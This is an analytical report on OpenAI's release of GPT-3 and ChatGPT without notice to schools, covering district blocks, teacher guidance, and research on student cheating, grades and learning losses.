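OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, asking how risky and open-ended it was, who would use it, and how the customer would deal with misuse. It was most concerned about applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any request they liked. *Questions on Usage Guidelines*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum that seems to be from 2022, quotes the rules as a developer found them. In those rules, OpenAI banned applications for plagiarism and academic dishonesty and told developers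 not to let users write free-form requests.

OpenAI did not apply the second rule to itself. On 18 November 2021 it ended the waiting list for access to its Playground, a web page where account holders could type anything they wanted. OpenAI (2021) explained that its safeguards had improved, with newer models that followed instructions better, a free filter that caught some harmful content, and staff who could review applications and monitor use. It prohibited content including hate, spam, malware and political campaigning. A student in a supported country could now request an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* without waiting for approval or breaking any of those rules.

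On OpenAI's forum, a user called bakztfuture predicted in *My Biggest 2022 Prediction* that GPT-3 would take over schools and college campuses. Someone replied that undergraduates could now sign up and write essays in the Playground, and that this looked like the sort of product OpenAI would refuse to approve from anybody else. A university lecturer in the same thread had tested GPT-3 on scientific writing and found it useless.

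### Early warnings to teachers

Teachers could have read about GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Getting Smart's *Welcome To Human-Computer Co-Creation*, published in August 2020, compared the model to "a clever student trying to fake their way through a course".

Mike Sharples was thinking about how to promote a book he had co-written on computers as storytellers when he realised that students could use the same systems to write essays. His Twitter thread about it drew 43,000 engagements, as Sharples (2022) recalled in a journal article. In June 2022 he showed readers of a London School of Economics blog a graduate-level essay that GPT-3 had written. He said the technology could be a "gift for student cheats" but also a teaching assistant, and was certain only that it would disrupt education. He told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that teachers and policymakers would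 probably look for software to catch AI essays and that most of it would fail.

Students were already using AI to write their schoolwork by 2022. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes a Vice article from that year about a first-year biochemistry student, known online as innovate_rye, who was getting A grades with AI-written work.

That summer, the former educator Bill Daggett told the American superintendents' association about GPT-3 in a keynote speech at a conference in Washington. *This Technology Can Write Student Essays* (Kwapo, 2022) reports that the audience felt both awe and dread. Ray McNulty, a former education commissioner of Vermont, ran a session in which participants listed possible good and bad effects, because he wanted districts to know what was coming. Kwapo, an Education Week reporter, then opened a free trial account and got a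 clear four-paragraph essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. An essay on the Webb telescope was weaker, giving the launch date as 2018 instead of 2021.

One of Kwapo's interviewees, Alistair Van Moere of the education company MetaMetrics, thought GPT-3 would reach the mainstream "in a few years' time". ChatGPT appeared less than four months later. He and the others were right about the effect but could only guess at the date. Only OpenAI could have told superintendents that a free chatbot was due before the end of term, and a warning without a date gave a busy district little reason to rewrite its courses that autumn. Sydney Montgomery, who ran a company selling an AI outlining tool, told Kwapo that businesses building such tools needed to consult teachers.

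### From stages to iterative deployment

OpenAI's reasons for handling GPT-3 differently from GPT-2 became the basis of iterative deployment. Selling access to GPT-3 brought in money for research, and the model was too large for most organisations to run themselves. Most important here, selling access gave OpenAI more control. It could not take GPT-2 back after publishing it, but it could cut off a GPT-3 customer who sent spam, or tighten the rules for everyone. It therefore thought it safer to start with few users and add more over time.

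The company also said that it could not foresee every consequence and wanted to learn from real use how to deploy later systems. This changed the purpose of a release. Researchers had studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public got them, but customers' use of GPT-3 became a large part of the study.

There is a good argument for this approach, since four research partners had spent months on GPT-2 without reporting on homework, and ordinary students discovered that use of GPT-3 by themselves. But OpenAI hardly needed students to discover it if its rules already banned academic dishonesty. The control OpenAI had gained was also poorly suited to the problem. The company could recognise and ban a spammer, but a student's request for 800 words on *Macbeth* looks much like anyone else's, and the teacher who has to mark the result is not a customer, so the teacher's complaint would not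 show up in the company's records.

Meanwhile OpenAI began checking applications after launch instead of before. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that from 25 October 2022 developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, the company stopped requiring them to register applications. *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, quotes the company's explanation that monitoring would better prevent misuse and reduce "up-front friction for developers". The ban on academic dishonesty was still in the policies in 2025, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions no change to it.

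## ChatGPT's launch and the schools' response, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after telling its staff to prepare it for the public. Until mid-November 2022, the company had planned to release GPT-4, its next and much stronger model, early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported the change of plan in a column that Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose's sources inside the company told him that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first and thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Staff therefore updated a chatbot that OpenAI had never released.

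### The decision

According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the chatbot grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team gave GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, a similar conversational interface. Some of the team considered narrowing the product to help with meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted to keep it broad. Schulman and Altman also argued for an early release, while others preferred to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished. The decision about scope mattered to schools as well as the decision about timing, since a tool for meetings would have been little use for homework.

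About 50 friends and family members tried the prototype, and Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, emailed each of them daily. Roughly a tenth used it every day, and two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Heaven (2023), who interviewed four of the people involved for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, adds that outside groups tried to make the model misbehave and that some "trusted users" had early access. OpenAI then released it to the entire public, with no intermediate stage in which, for example, a few school districts could have tried it for a month.

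Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to succeed. In a poll on the company's internal chat, most staff predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues called a guess of one million wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes an article in The Atlantic that puts the highest bet at 100,000 and reports that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Roose's sources put the total at more than 30 million two months after launch, while Reich and Dukes give 100 million.

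These low expectations are OpenAI's best excuse for not warning schools, since a company that expects 50,000 visitors has little reason to write to every education ministry. But the excuse no longer applied a week later, when OpenAI knew its forecast had been far too low and many schools still had a couple of weeks of term left.

The team's reasoning about risk is harder to excuse. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team had not seen the model as "a completely new risk". Programmers had already had access to GPT-3.5 for almost a year. ChatGPT produced some unwanted text in testing, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds. Schulman worried mainly that the model made things up, but in the company's limited tests it did so slightly less than other models. The team concluded that ChatGPT was safe to release because it was no worse than the models already available.

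This comparison covered only what the model wrote, not who could use it. Schulman told Heaven that the models' technical abilities did not differ much, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". OpenAI therefore judged ChatGPT's safety using a comparison that left out the change that made it a hit.

As far as the participants recall, the school year also played no part in the choice of launch date. Turley told The Verge that he would not have shipped something just before a winter holiday week "if I had known it was going to be a big deal". He was thinking of his colleagues, who had cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and were about to go home.

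In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the free service a "research preview" and a step in its iterative deployment. It admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", reacted unpredictably to small changes in wording, was wordy, guessed what unclear questions meant, and sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias. These warnings were candid and useful for anyone about to rely on the chatbot, but they did not mention schools, homework or cheating, although one of the announcement's examples was a history question. Asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, ChatGPT pointed out the error and then wrote a neat paragraph on what would have surprised him.

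OpenAI invited ChatGPT users to report bad outputs and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best feedback. It was especially interested in harm that might occur in ordinary use. But a competent essay would not count as a bad output, and the feedback form was inside the product. Like OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-3, the form was unlikely to pick up complaints from teachers who did not use ChatGPT.

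OpenAI's board had no more warning of ChatGPT's launch than teachers did. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, a former director, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). She gave the same account under oath in May 2026, in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

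Neither witness is neutral. Toner sat on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, while Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Still, they agree on the basic fact, and Toner had stated it two years before the trial. She also testified that the silence did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). OpenAI's managers seem to have regarded the launch as too small to announce to anybody in advance, so they did not single schools out for neglect.

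### Were teachers consulted?

The participants' accounts do not mention a teacher, school or exam board among those who saw ChatGPT early. A few of the 50 friends and relatives who tried it may have been teachers, but nobody asked them to speak for schools.

Pedersen (2024) writes in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* that OpenAI intended ChatGPT in 2022 as an assistant for educators. Pedersen's evidence is a page that was on OpenAI's website in May 2023. The page shows what the company wanted from teachers six months after the launch, not what it had planned before, and the launch announcement suggests that it had not planned anything for them.

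OpenAI's later statements also suggest that its work with educators began after the release. In January 2023, after New York City's block became news, a spokesperson, Alex Beck, said that the company did not want people to use ChatGPT to mislead "in schools or anywhere else". Beck said OpenAI was already developing ways to identify its text, and it released a detector at the end of the month. The statement, which appears in Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*, also said, "We look forward to working with educators on useful solutions."

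Altman was blunter in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *CEO Behind ChatGPT Says Schools Need to Get Over Their Cheating Fears*. "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class," he said. He conceded that generative text was "a more extreme version" of the same thing, and argued that its benefits were more extreme too. He said that he took educators' concerns seriously and that OpenAI would test watermarks, but he warned that "a determined person will get around them". This prediction was reasonable, and his candour was more useful to schools than a promise of reliable detection would have been. But he presumably meant society by "we", while teachers and exam boards had to do the adapting, and they had most of two decades to adapt to calculators.

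At a business-school conference later in 2023, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, recalled the first reaction to ChatGPT: "Teachers thought it was the worst thing that had ever happened." Within a few months, Lightcap said, they had begun to see benefits. Tong's Reuters article, *OpenAI explores how to get ChatGPT into classrooms*, also quotes a spokesperson who said the company was engaging with educators "to inform them of ChatGPT's capabilities". This was worthwhile, but students had already been using the product for most of a year. OpenAI expected to set up an education team the following year.

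### Blocks in Los Angeles and New York

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on all its networks and devices in December 2022, within weeks of the launch. It did so to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*.

New York City, the largest district, confirmed its own block early in January 2023, about five weeks after the launch. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* cites the department's concerns about "negative impacts on student learning" and about the safety and accuracy of the content. A spokesperson added that quick answers do not build critical thinking. The department told Government Technology that it had imposed the block in December, after schools requested it, so the pressure came at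 least partly from the schools themselves.

Other districts did the same, including Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland, Tech Policy Press reported in 2026. Fairfax County in Virginia also banned the chatbot. In Cobb County, Georgia, however, a district spokesperson told Chalkbeat that ChatGPT could be a valuable tool in the hands of a good teacher.

New York's measure was milder than the bans newspapers reported. The department put ChatGPT on its list of restricted websites, which also included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, according to Education Week (2023). Schools could ask for access to use the site or study the technology behind it.

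The blocks worked poorly mainly because a district can filter only its own equipment, as Chalkbeat pointed out when New York confirmed its block. They were most effective in classrooms, where teachers could already watch students' screens, and had no effect on the family computers where students might write essays.

Blocking ChatGPT also affected students unequally. Those who depended on a school laptop lost access altogether, while those with their own phones and computers lost little. It also slowed down the teachers who most needed to learn what the chatbot could do, since they now had to ask for permission to try it at work. A block was easy to impose and did keep ChatGPT out of lessons where teachers didn't want it, so it was defensible as a stopgap, but it could hardly have kept students from using ChatGPT for unsupervised work.

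New York reversed its restriction on ChatGPT on 18 May 2023. Banks (2023), the city's schools chancellor, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers, though he called the initial caution justified. He said that schools could request ChatGPT under the restriction, but that it had also signalled fear and prompted more than 1,000 news articles. He promised teachers examples, a toolkit for discussing AI in lessons, and a shared collection of what other schools had found.

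Banks's account is useful evidence on whether notice would have helped. He gives two main reasons for the change of mind: talks with technology companies about their products, and the advice of teachers who were already using AI in class. At a middle school in Queens, students were questioning ChatGPT and checking its answers, and teachers were trying it for lesson plans and grading. The talks could have taken place before the launch if OpenAI had asked for them, but teachers could not have gained this experience with a chatbot that wasn't out yet, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's policy of learning from use. Early access for a handful of schools would have supplied some of that experience without the rush, but it would have slowed the launch.

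### Who explained ChatGPT to schools

In February 2023, after several students at a Florida high school were accused of using ChatGPT to write essays, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media sent 60 public records requests to state education departments and a few large districts. The replies came to thousands of pages, and some took years to arrive. The emails and documents described in 404 Media's *American Schools Were Deeply Unprepared for ChatGPT, Public Records Show* all date from January to March 2023, so they are unusually good evidence of what officials knew at the time, rather than what they later remembered.

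Some states replied that they had not thought about ChatGPT. Others had hired consultants to train teachers and principals. Some of these trainers belonged to organisations that openly promoted AI or had backing from technology companies, and their presentations largely encouraged teachers to use it in class. The trainers included some "challenges" in every presentation, but none of them warned that some students would come to rely on a chatbot for almost all their work.

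The records show that when a superintendent needed quick advice about a technology its developer had not explained, it came from people who had a reason to be enthusiastic. This does not prove that a better-informed department would have done much better. Officials may have discussed ChatGPT without writing anything down, and 404 Media accepts that schools may have had no means of preventing what happened.

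Many others learned about ChatGPT from the press, whose coverage was not much calmer. Pedersen examined how Canada's *Globe and Mail* and *The Economist* covered the chatbot up to 20 May 2023. In the 44 *Globe* articles that touched on education, some form of the word "cheat" appeared 53 times. On 15 December 2022, just over two weeks after the launch, a Toronto librarian called ChatGPT "the perfect essay mill" in the *Globe*. Pedersen argues that this mixture of awe and alarm kept universities from approaching the technology in a measured way. Two publications are a narrow sample, and the librarian's concern was reasonable, but the coverage gave universities little practical help.

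### What teachers needed to know

In *More than Model Documentation*, Tan and Subramonyam (2023) studied the same gap from the classroom side. The two Stanford researchers interviewed 22 middle- and high-school teachers, mostly of English and social studies, whose classes involve a lot of writing. They recruited the teachers through Stanford's alumni networks and partner districts and paid each $100 for a Zoom interview of 90 to 120 minutes.

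Each teacher first described how new classroom software normally arrives, then read OpenAI's model card for GPT-3, a technical document in which a developer describes a model's training data, measured performance and known limitations. The first 14 teachers then explored ChatGPT freely while thinking aloud, as if preparing a report on it for their district. They struggled, so the researchers gave the last eight a more guided exercise. Each chose one use, such as writing feedback on student work, explained how they would do it without AI, and tested whether ChatGPT could meet the same needs.

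ChatGPT was the first AI tool that nearly all of the teachers had come across in education. They heard about it from the news, colleagues, podcasts and social media. One was getting TikTok videos that showed teachers how to plan lessons with AI, along with others that told students how to cheat on essays. By contrast, a teacher whose school used the writing program Writable could meet a company representative, who would help connect the program to the gradebook and discuss what students should do with it.

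The researchers sorted the teachers' questions into 11 categories and checked each against what OpenAI had published, including material released after the interviews. Little of OpenAI's material was meant for classrooms.

| What teachers wanted to know | What OpenAI's documents provided |
|---|---|
| Is what students type private, and does it train the model? | A privacy policy that teachers did not find; some asked ChatGPT itself and got false answers |
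| Will anyone alert the school if a student writes about self-harm? | No procedure |
| How well does it summarise a novel or a historical text? | No results for classroom tasks |
| Which textbooks and authors has it learned from? | General sources of training data, not particular works |
| When may students use it, and do detectors work? | A warning that detectors are inaccurate, and advice to have students share their conversations |
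| How can a teacher include a marking rubric in a request? | No guidance |

OpenAI was mostly honest in the model card but wrote it for people who build software. Developers care how a model scores on standard tests, but a teacher wants to know whether it will misread chapter nine of the set book. According to the card, the model had learned from text on the internet, and one teacher asked whether that text included any books by Black authors. With an answer, the teacher could have judged whether to trust ChatGPT on a question about race in a novel.

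Without such answers, teachers guessed at how ChatGPT worked. Several thought it looked things up like a search engine, so they trusted its facts too much. One assumed that its study guide for an American history exam came from the websites of well-known test-preparation publishers. Some were confident that they or detection software could recognise ChatGPT's style. The chatbot also changed while teachers were learning to use it, and several found that it would no longer grade student work.

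The 22 participants were volunteers, many with links to one university, so the study cannot show how common each worry was. It is better evidence of what a developer would learn by asking teachers. The payments totaled $2,200 and the interviews took between 33 and 44 hours, a modest effort for a company with around 375 employees. The teachers were reacting to a released product, and some of their questions occurred to them only after they had used it, but questions about privacy, minimum age and self-harm were predictable in November 2022.

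Tan and Subramonyam doubt that a longer document would solve the problem. They propose interactive documentation, which lets teachers explore what the model can do on a real task from class. If they are right, a letter telling schools the release date would not have been enough. Teachers would also have needed time with the chatbot and someone to answer their questions.

### OpenAI's advice to teachers

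In the months after the launch, OpenAI published a page of notes for educators. It repeated warnings like those in the model card and, as Pedersen records from May 2023, listed seven ways teachers were already experimenting with ChatGPT, including drafting lesson plans, writing quiz questions, adjusting a text to different reading levels, giving feedback on grammar, and having students criticise something the AI had written. The ideas were sensible, but teachers had worked them out on their own during the school year.

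In August 2023, nine months after the launch and in time for the new American school year, OpenAI replaced the page with a guide, *Teaching with AI*, and a list of answers to common questions. Tan and Subramonyam found the guide's examples "few and abstract" and thought it gave little help with deciding why a class should use ChatGPT. The most valuable part was probably OpenAI's admission that AI detectors are inaccurate, given how many teachers trusted them.

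Even the minimum age for using ChatGPT was hard to establish. Tan and Subramonyam report that OpenAI's documents ruled out use by minors without giving a clear age limit. Later that year, Tong wrote that users had to be over 13 and needed a parent's permission until 18, and noted that most countries had no age verification. A teacher planning a lesson for 14-year-olds in early 2023 could not easily tell whether the students were allowed to use ChatGPT.

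### Teachers who welcomed it

Many teachers welcomed ChatGPT. Cherie Shields, who taught high-school English in Sandy, Oregon, wrote in an opinion piece quoted by Gizmodo that teachers should work with "its astonishing ability to improve student writing". She suggested that students ask it how to improve an essay, then write a new version by hand using what they had learned. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, told Chalkbeat that a class could take ChatGPT's answer to an essay question as a "baseline" and work out how to beat it. He thought New York's block was counterproductive and blamed formulaic assignments for making the chatbot a threat.

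Teachers also used ChatGPT for tasks unrelated to students' essays, such as writing emails to parents and recommendation letters and simplifying readings. In universities, an open group called #creativeHE began collecting creative ideas for teaching with AI. Because the website was free, none of this required a purchasing committee, and a teacher in a poor district got the same tool on the same day as a teacher in a rich one. One of Tan and Subramonyam's interviewees, who was concerned about students in low-income areas, argued that "we should have access to it too". If OpenAI had limited access to selected partners for a year, those partners would probably have been well-connected institutions, as they were for GPT-2.

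This is a strong argument for releasing ChatGPT widely, but a weaker one for releasing it without notice. Shields's and Stevens's lessons would have worked just as well if their districts had known a month ahead. Giving notice would have meant giving up secrecy, because a letter to thousands of school districts would soon have reached OpenAI's rivals, and fear of rivals was one reason it hurried. The company would also have had to decide earlier, since a decision in mid-November left at most two weeks to warn anybody.

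Waiting would not by itself have spared the schools. OpenAI had originally planned to release chatbots built on GPT-4 early in 2023, also in the middle of the school year, and GPT-4 wrote considerably better essays than the model ChatGPT launched with. The extra weeks would have helped teachers only if somebody had told them what was coming.

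## What changed in cheating, learning and school rules

How much OpenAI owed schools in November 2022 depends partly on how much harm followed ChatGPT's launch and how much of that harm a warning could have prevented. Researchers have now had four years to study the effects. American high-school students admit to cheating about as often as they did before ChatGPT. But marks for unsupervised work have become weaker evidence of skill, and several large studies suggest that many students who use chatbots for homework learn less.

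### How many students cheat

Victor Lee and Denise Pope, education researchers at Stanford University, were among the few who had surveyed high schools about cheating before ChatGPT came out. Challenge Success' *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compares anonymous answers their team collected at three schools before and after November 2022. Overall cheating stayed about level, though trends differed by type. Spector (2023), in *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, reported that the rate might have fallen slightly. Most students thought a chatbot should not write an entire paper, but some supported using one to get started or to explain a new idea. A year and a half after the launch, the team ran a larger survey of 4,354 students in six schools and found the same pattern, according to Challenge Success' *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*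 (2026).

These surveys are good evidence that ChatGPT did not quickly turn large numbers of honest students into cheats. They are less useful for measuring how much schoolwork chatbots were doing, because a student who copied a friend's worksheet in 2021 and had a chatbot do all her homework in 2024 could count as one cheat in both years.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that students may be embarrassed to admit cheating and may disagree about what counts as cheating with AI. They cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which a fifth relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it, though some may have been telling the truth.

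Teenagers report more chatbot misuse by their classmates than by themselves. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers. Nearly 60 percent said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often, but only 10 percent said they relied on chatbots for most or all of their own schoolwork. The first figure probably overstates cheating, because one notorious case can convince a whole year group that everybody cheats. Teenagers probably also underreport their own use.

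### An exam with invented students

Researchers at the University of Reading in England tested whether examiners would notice work written by a chatbot (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). In summer 2023, they entered 33 invented students for home exams in five psychology modules. Three modules asked for four short answers within two and a half hours, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay within eight. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question and submitted its answers almost unedited. The markers, who did not know about the test, received the 63 GPT-4 scripts among 1,134 real ones.

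The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, or 6 percent, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 essays. On average, the AI scripts scored about 5 percentage points above the real students', which is half a degree class. The AI scripts did worse only in the final-year module, but the researchers submitted just three there, too few to show that harder work is safe from AI cheating. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, so the comparison is not strictly between AI and unaided students.

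By that summer ChatGPT had been in the news for half a year. Nearly all the markers knew that it threatened exams, and the department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true or cited sources that did not fit. This helped them very little. Advance notice would have protected these exams only if it had given the university time to move them back into a hall.

### Marks for homework and marks for exams

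Texas law requires public universities to put their syllabi online. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) used these syllabi to see what 319 courses at one large Texas university required of students in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. He measured the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding, which chatbots do best, and followed 507,076 enrolments in the autumns from 2018 to 2025.

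After the launch, the share of A grades rose by an estimated 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. Writing and coding made up 24 percent of the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 points. The average share of A grades rose by a similar amount, from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

Chirikov separated the courses by how much homework counted towards the final grade. Where it counted for less than the median of 30 percent, the effect of writing and coding tasks was small and not statistically significant. Where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. If students had learned more with AI, or if better students had chosen these courses, grades should have risen in the exam-heavy courses too. Courses with many oral presentations, which a chatbot cannot give, showed no such rise.

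Grades at American universities were rising long before chatbots. Chirikov notes that the share of A grades at Harvard went from 24 percent in 2005 to 60 percent in 2025. The contrast between homework-heavy and exam-heavy courses is therefore much better evidence of chatbots' effect than the overall rise, though it comes from one selective university and Chirikov could not see who used AI.

### What students learned

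A student can use a chatbot without cheating and still learn less from the work. Three large studies compared students' scores with and without access to AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in mathematics classes. Some students practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without giving away the answer, and some with neither. All of them then took a test on the topic without AI.

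The second study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), is much larger but not randomised. It followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. Students reported when they had first used a chatbot, and the local education bureau supplied their homework marks and exam results. The researchers compared the change in each student's marks after that date with the change among students who never started. The two groups' marks were almost identical beforehand.

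Rismanchian and colleagues studied ALEKS, an American mathematics platform that more than 400 colleges use to place new students in the right course. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to move lines and points on the screen. Some students took the placement test under supervision and some did not.

| Study | When students could use AI | When they could not |
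|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice scores up 48% | Test scores down 17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Practice scores up 127% | Test scores unchanged |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Homework scores up 18% | Monthly exam scores down 20% |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Odds of a correct answer up 85% | Odds of a correct answer down 25% |

The Turkish trial is the best evidence of cause because it assigned the chatbots at random. The researchers thought students had used the plain version as a "crutch" (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). Hints seemed to help, but students who had practised with them did no better on the test than those who had worked alone, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may explain better, but they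 also make it easier to get an answer without thinking, so the loss might be smaller or larger if the trial were repeated today.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Rismanchian and colleagues cite three experiments by Liu and others, published in 2026, in which AI help improved people's work in mathematics and reading but left them less persistent and less successful when they continued without it. Strömberg and colleagues discuss a trial by Kestin and others in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. A trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria also produced a substantial gain. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed this research in 2026 and concluded that tools built for teaching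 do better than general-purpose chatbots.

### How far to trust the big numbers

The Chinese losses were large. Marks in the monthly exams fell over about six months and then stayed down. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and university fell by about 7 percent on average. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, they fell by 24 percent in the high school exam and 18 percent in the university exam. About 81 percent of AI users seemed to be having AI do their homework, since they finished it faster than the fastest non-users and got high marks for it but did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

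In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, called the fall in monthly exam scores extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. It was more than four times the gain from the Nigerian tutoring. He suggested that some other shock might have both lowered students' marks and pushed them towards AI. A parent leaving to work in another province, as many in China do, could have that effect. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who did not use AI had a fall of that size over six months. That makes it hard to believe that such shocks explain most of the loss, though Demombynes thinks they may explain a little. Another weakness is that students had to recall the start dates, sometimes from years earlier.

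The ALEKS result is smaller than it may look. A 25 percent fall in the odds takes a student from an 80 percent chance of answering correctly to 75 percent. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* gives a raw fall from about 80 to about 60 percent, but the researchers' estimate is safer because it follows the same questions over time. It is based on 6,698 supervised answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and presumably has an interest in attributing weaker results to chatbots rather than to its own product.

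Their evidence on study time is firmer because it comes from 3.2 million practice records. By autumn 2025, the time students spent on each word problem, relative to graph problems, had fallen from its level before ChatGPT by 27 percent in college, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school. Ten-year-olds showed no detectable change. Time spent on word problems also fell in unsupervised placement tests but held steady in supervised ones. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, it would have fallen in both.

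### The PISA results

In September 2026 the OECD published the 2025 results of PISA, its test of 15-year-olds, which more than 760,000 students took in 91 countries and economies. This was the first round to include questions about chatbots. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, students who did not use AI for particular tasks, such as summarising a text, drafting or doing research, scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. The OECD equates 20 points with about a year of schooling. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports a wider gap between students who never or almost never drafted with AI, who scored 509, and those who did so almost every day, who scored 481.

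The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same results, does not conclude that AI lowered the scores, because the gap may reflect who chooses to use AI and how. PISA tested each student once, so it cannot show whether daily users were weaker before they started. A 15-year-old who finds science hard has more reason to ask a chatbot. Family wealth is unlikely to explain the gap, since non-users tended to be poorer. But non-users also reported asking for help more readily than occasional users did, which might itself raise scores.

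Other results do not show consistent harm either. Students who asked chatbots to help them learn about once a week did as well as those who never asked. For summaries and research, moderate users scored higher than both rare and daily users. The 20-point gap in PISA is also smaller than the losses in China. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so the gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Scores on the Chinese monthly exams fell by 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when the researchers measured the drop within single subjects. The studies asked different questions, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that the Chinese figure holds everywhere.

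### What happened to the rules

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found in August 2026 that 70 percent of teenagers used AI for schoolwork. The following month, Chalkbeat published its review of what American states had told their schools, *State AI guidance for schools skirts cheating, leaving teachers without solutions* (Altavena, 2026). Most states had issued guidance, and at least 13 had passed laws on AI in education, but few gave concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating. Paige Wyatt, a high-school English teacher, told Altavena that administrators talked a lot about planning lessons with AI. She got no help catching cheating and paid for detection software herself. Some of her students were copying the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, which a rule against chatbots might not cover.

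State officials are understandably reluctant to recommend detectors, which can accuse honest students by mistake, but they could still have told schools how to move more writing into supervised lessons.

University teachers mostly had to write their own rules. The Texas university in Chirikov's study issued no central rule on students' use of AI, and by autumn 2025 about 63 percent of the 319 courses had a policy in the syllabus. A student taking five courses could easily have had different rules in three of them and no stated rule in the other two.

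Schools can act faster when a rule is simple and staff can see whether students obey it. The share of students in OECD countries whose schools ban phones from the premises rose from 34 percent in 2022 to nearly half in 2025. But phone bans, like the district blocks on ChatGPT, do little about the use of AI for homework. Many schools have put AI into their teaching instead. About six in ten students told the OECD they had been given a class task that involved judging the quality of AI-written information, although poorer students were less likely to have had one.

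### Why one release is hard to blame

Even if all these losses are real, it is hard to say how much of them ChatGPT caused. It was banned in mainland China, and the Chinese students mostly used Doubao, DeepSeek and other Chinese products instead. Their use of AI stayed low throughout 2023 and rose sharply in September 2024 and January 2025, when DeepSeek released new models. OpenAI may be partly responsible for starting the race that produced these rivals, but exam results cannot show how responsible it is.

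The timing does not settle the matter either. Students took up chatbots gradually, and the ALEKS figures decline quarter by quarter without a sudden drop. Rismanchian and colleagues moved the starting point to each of the four quarters between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, and their estimates changed by no more than about 30 percent. This is reassuring about the trend, but it also means that the data can't distinguish the effect of ChatGPT's launch from that of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Universities were also returning to ordinary teaching after the pandemic at about the same time.

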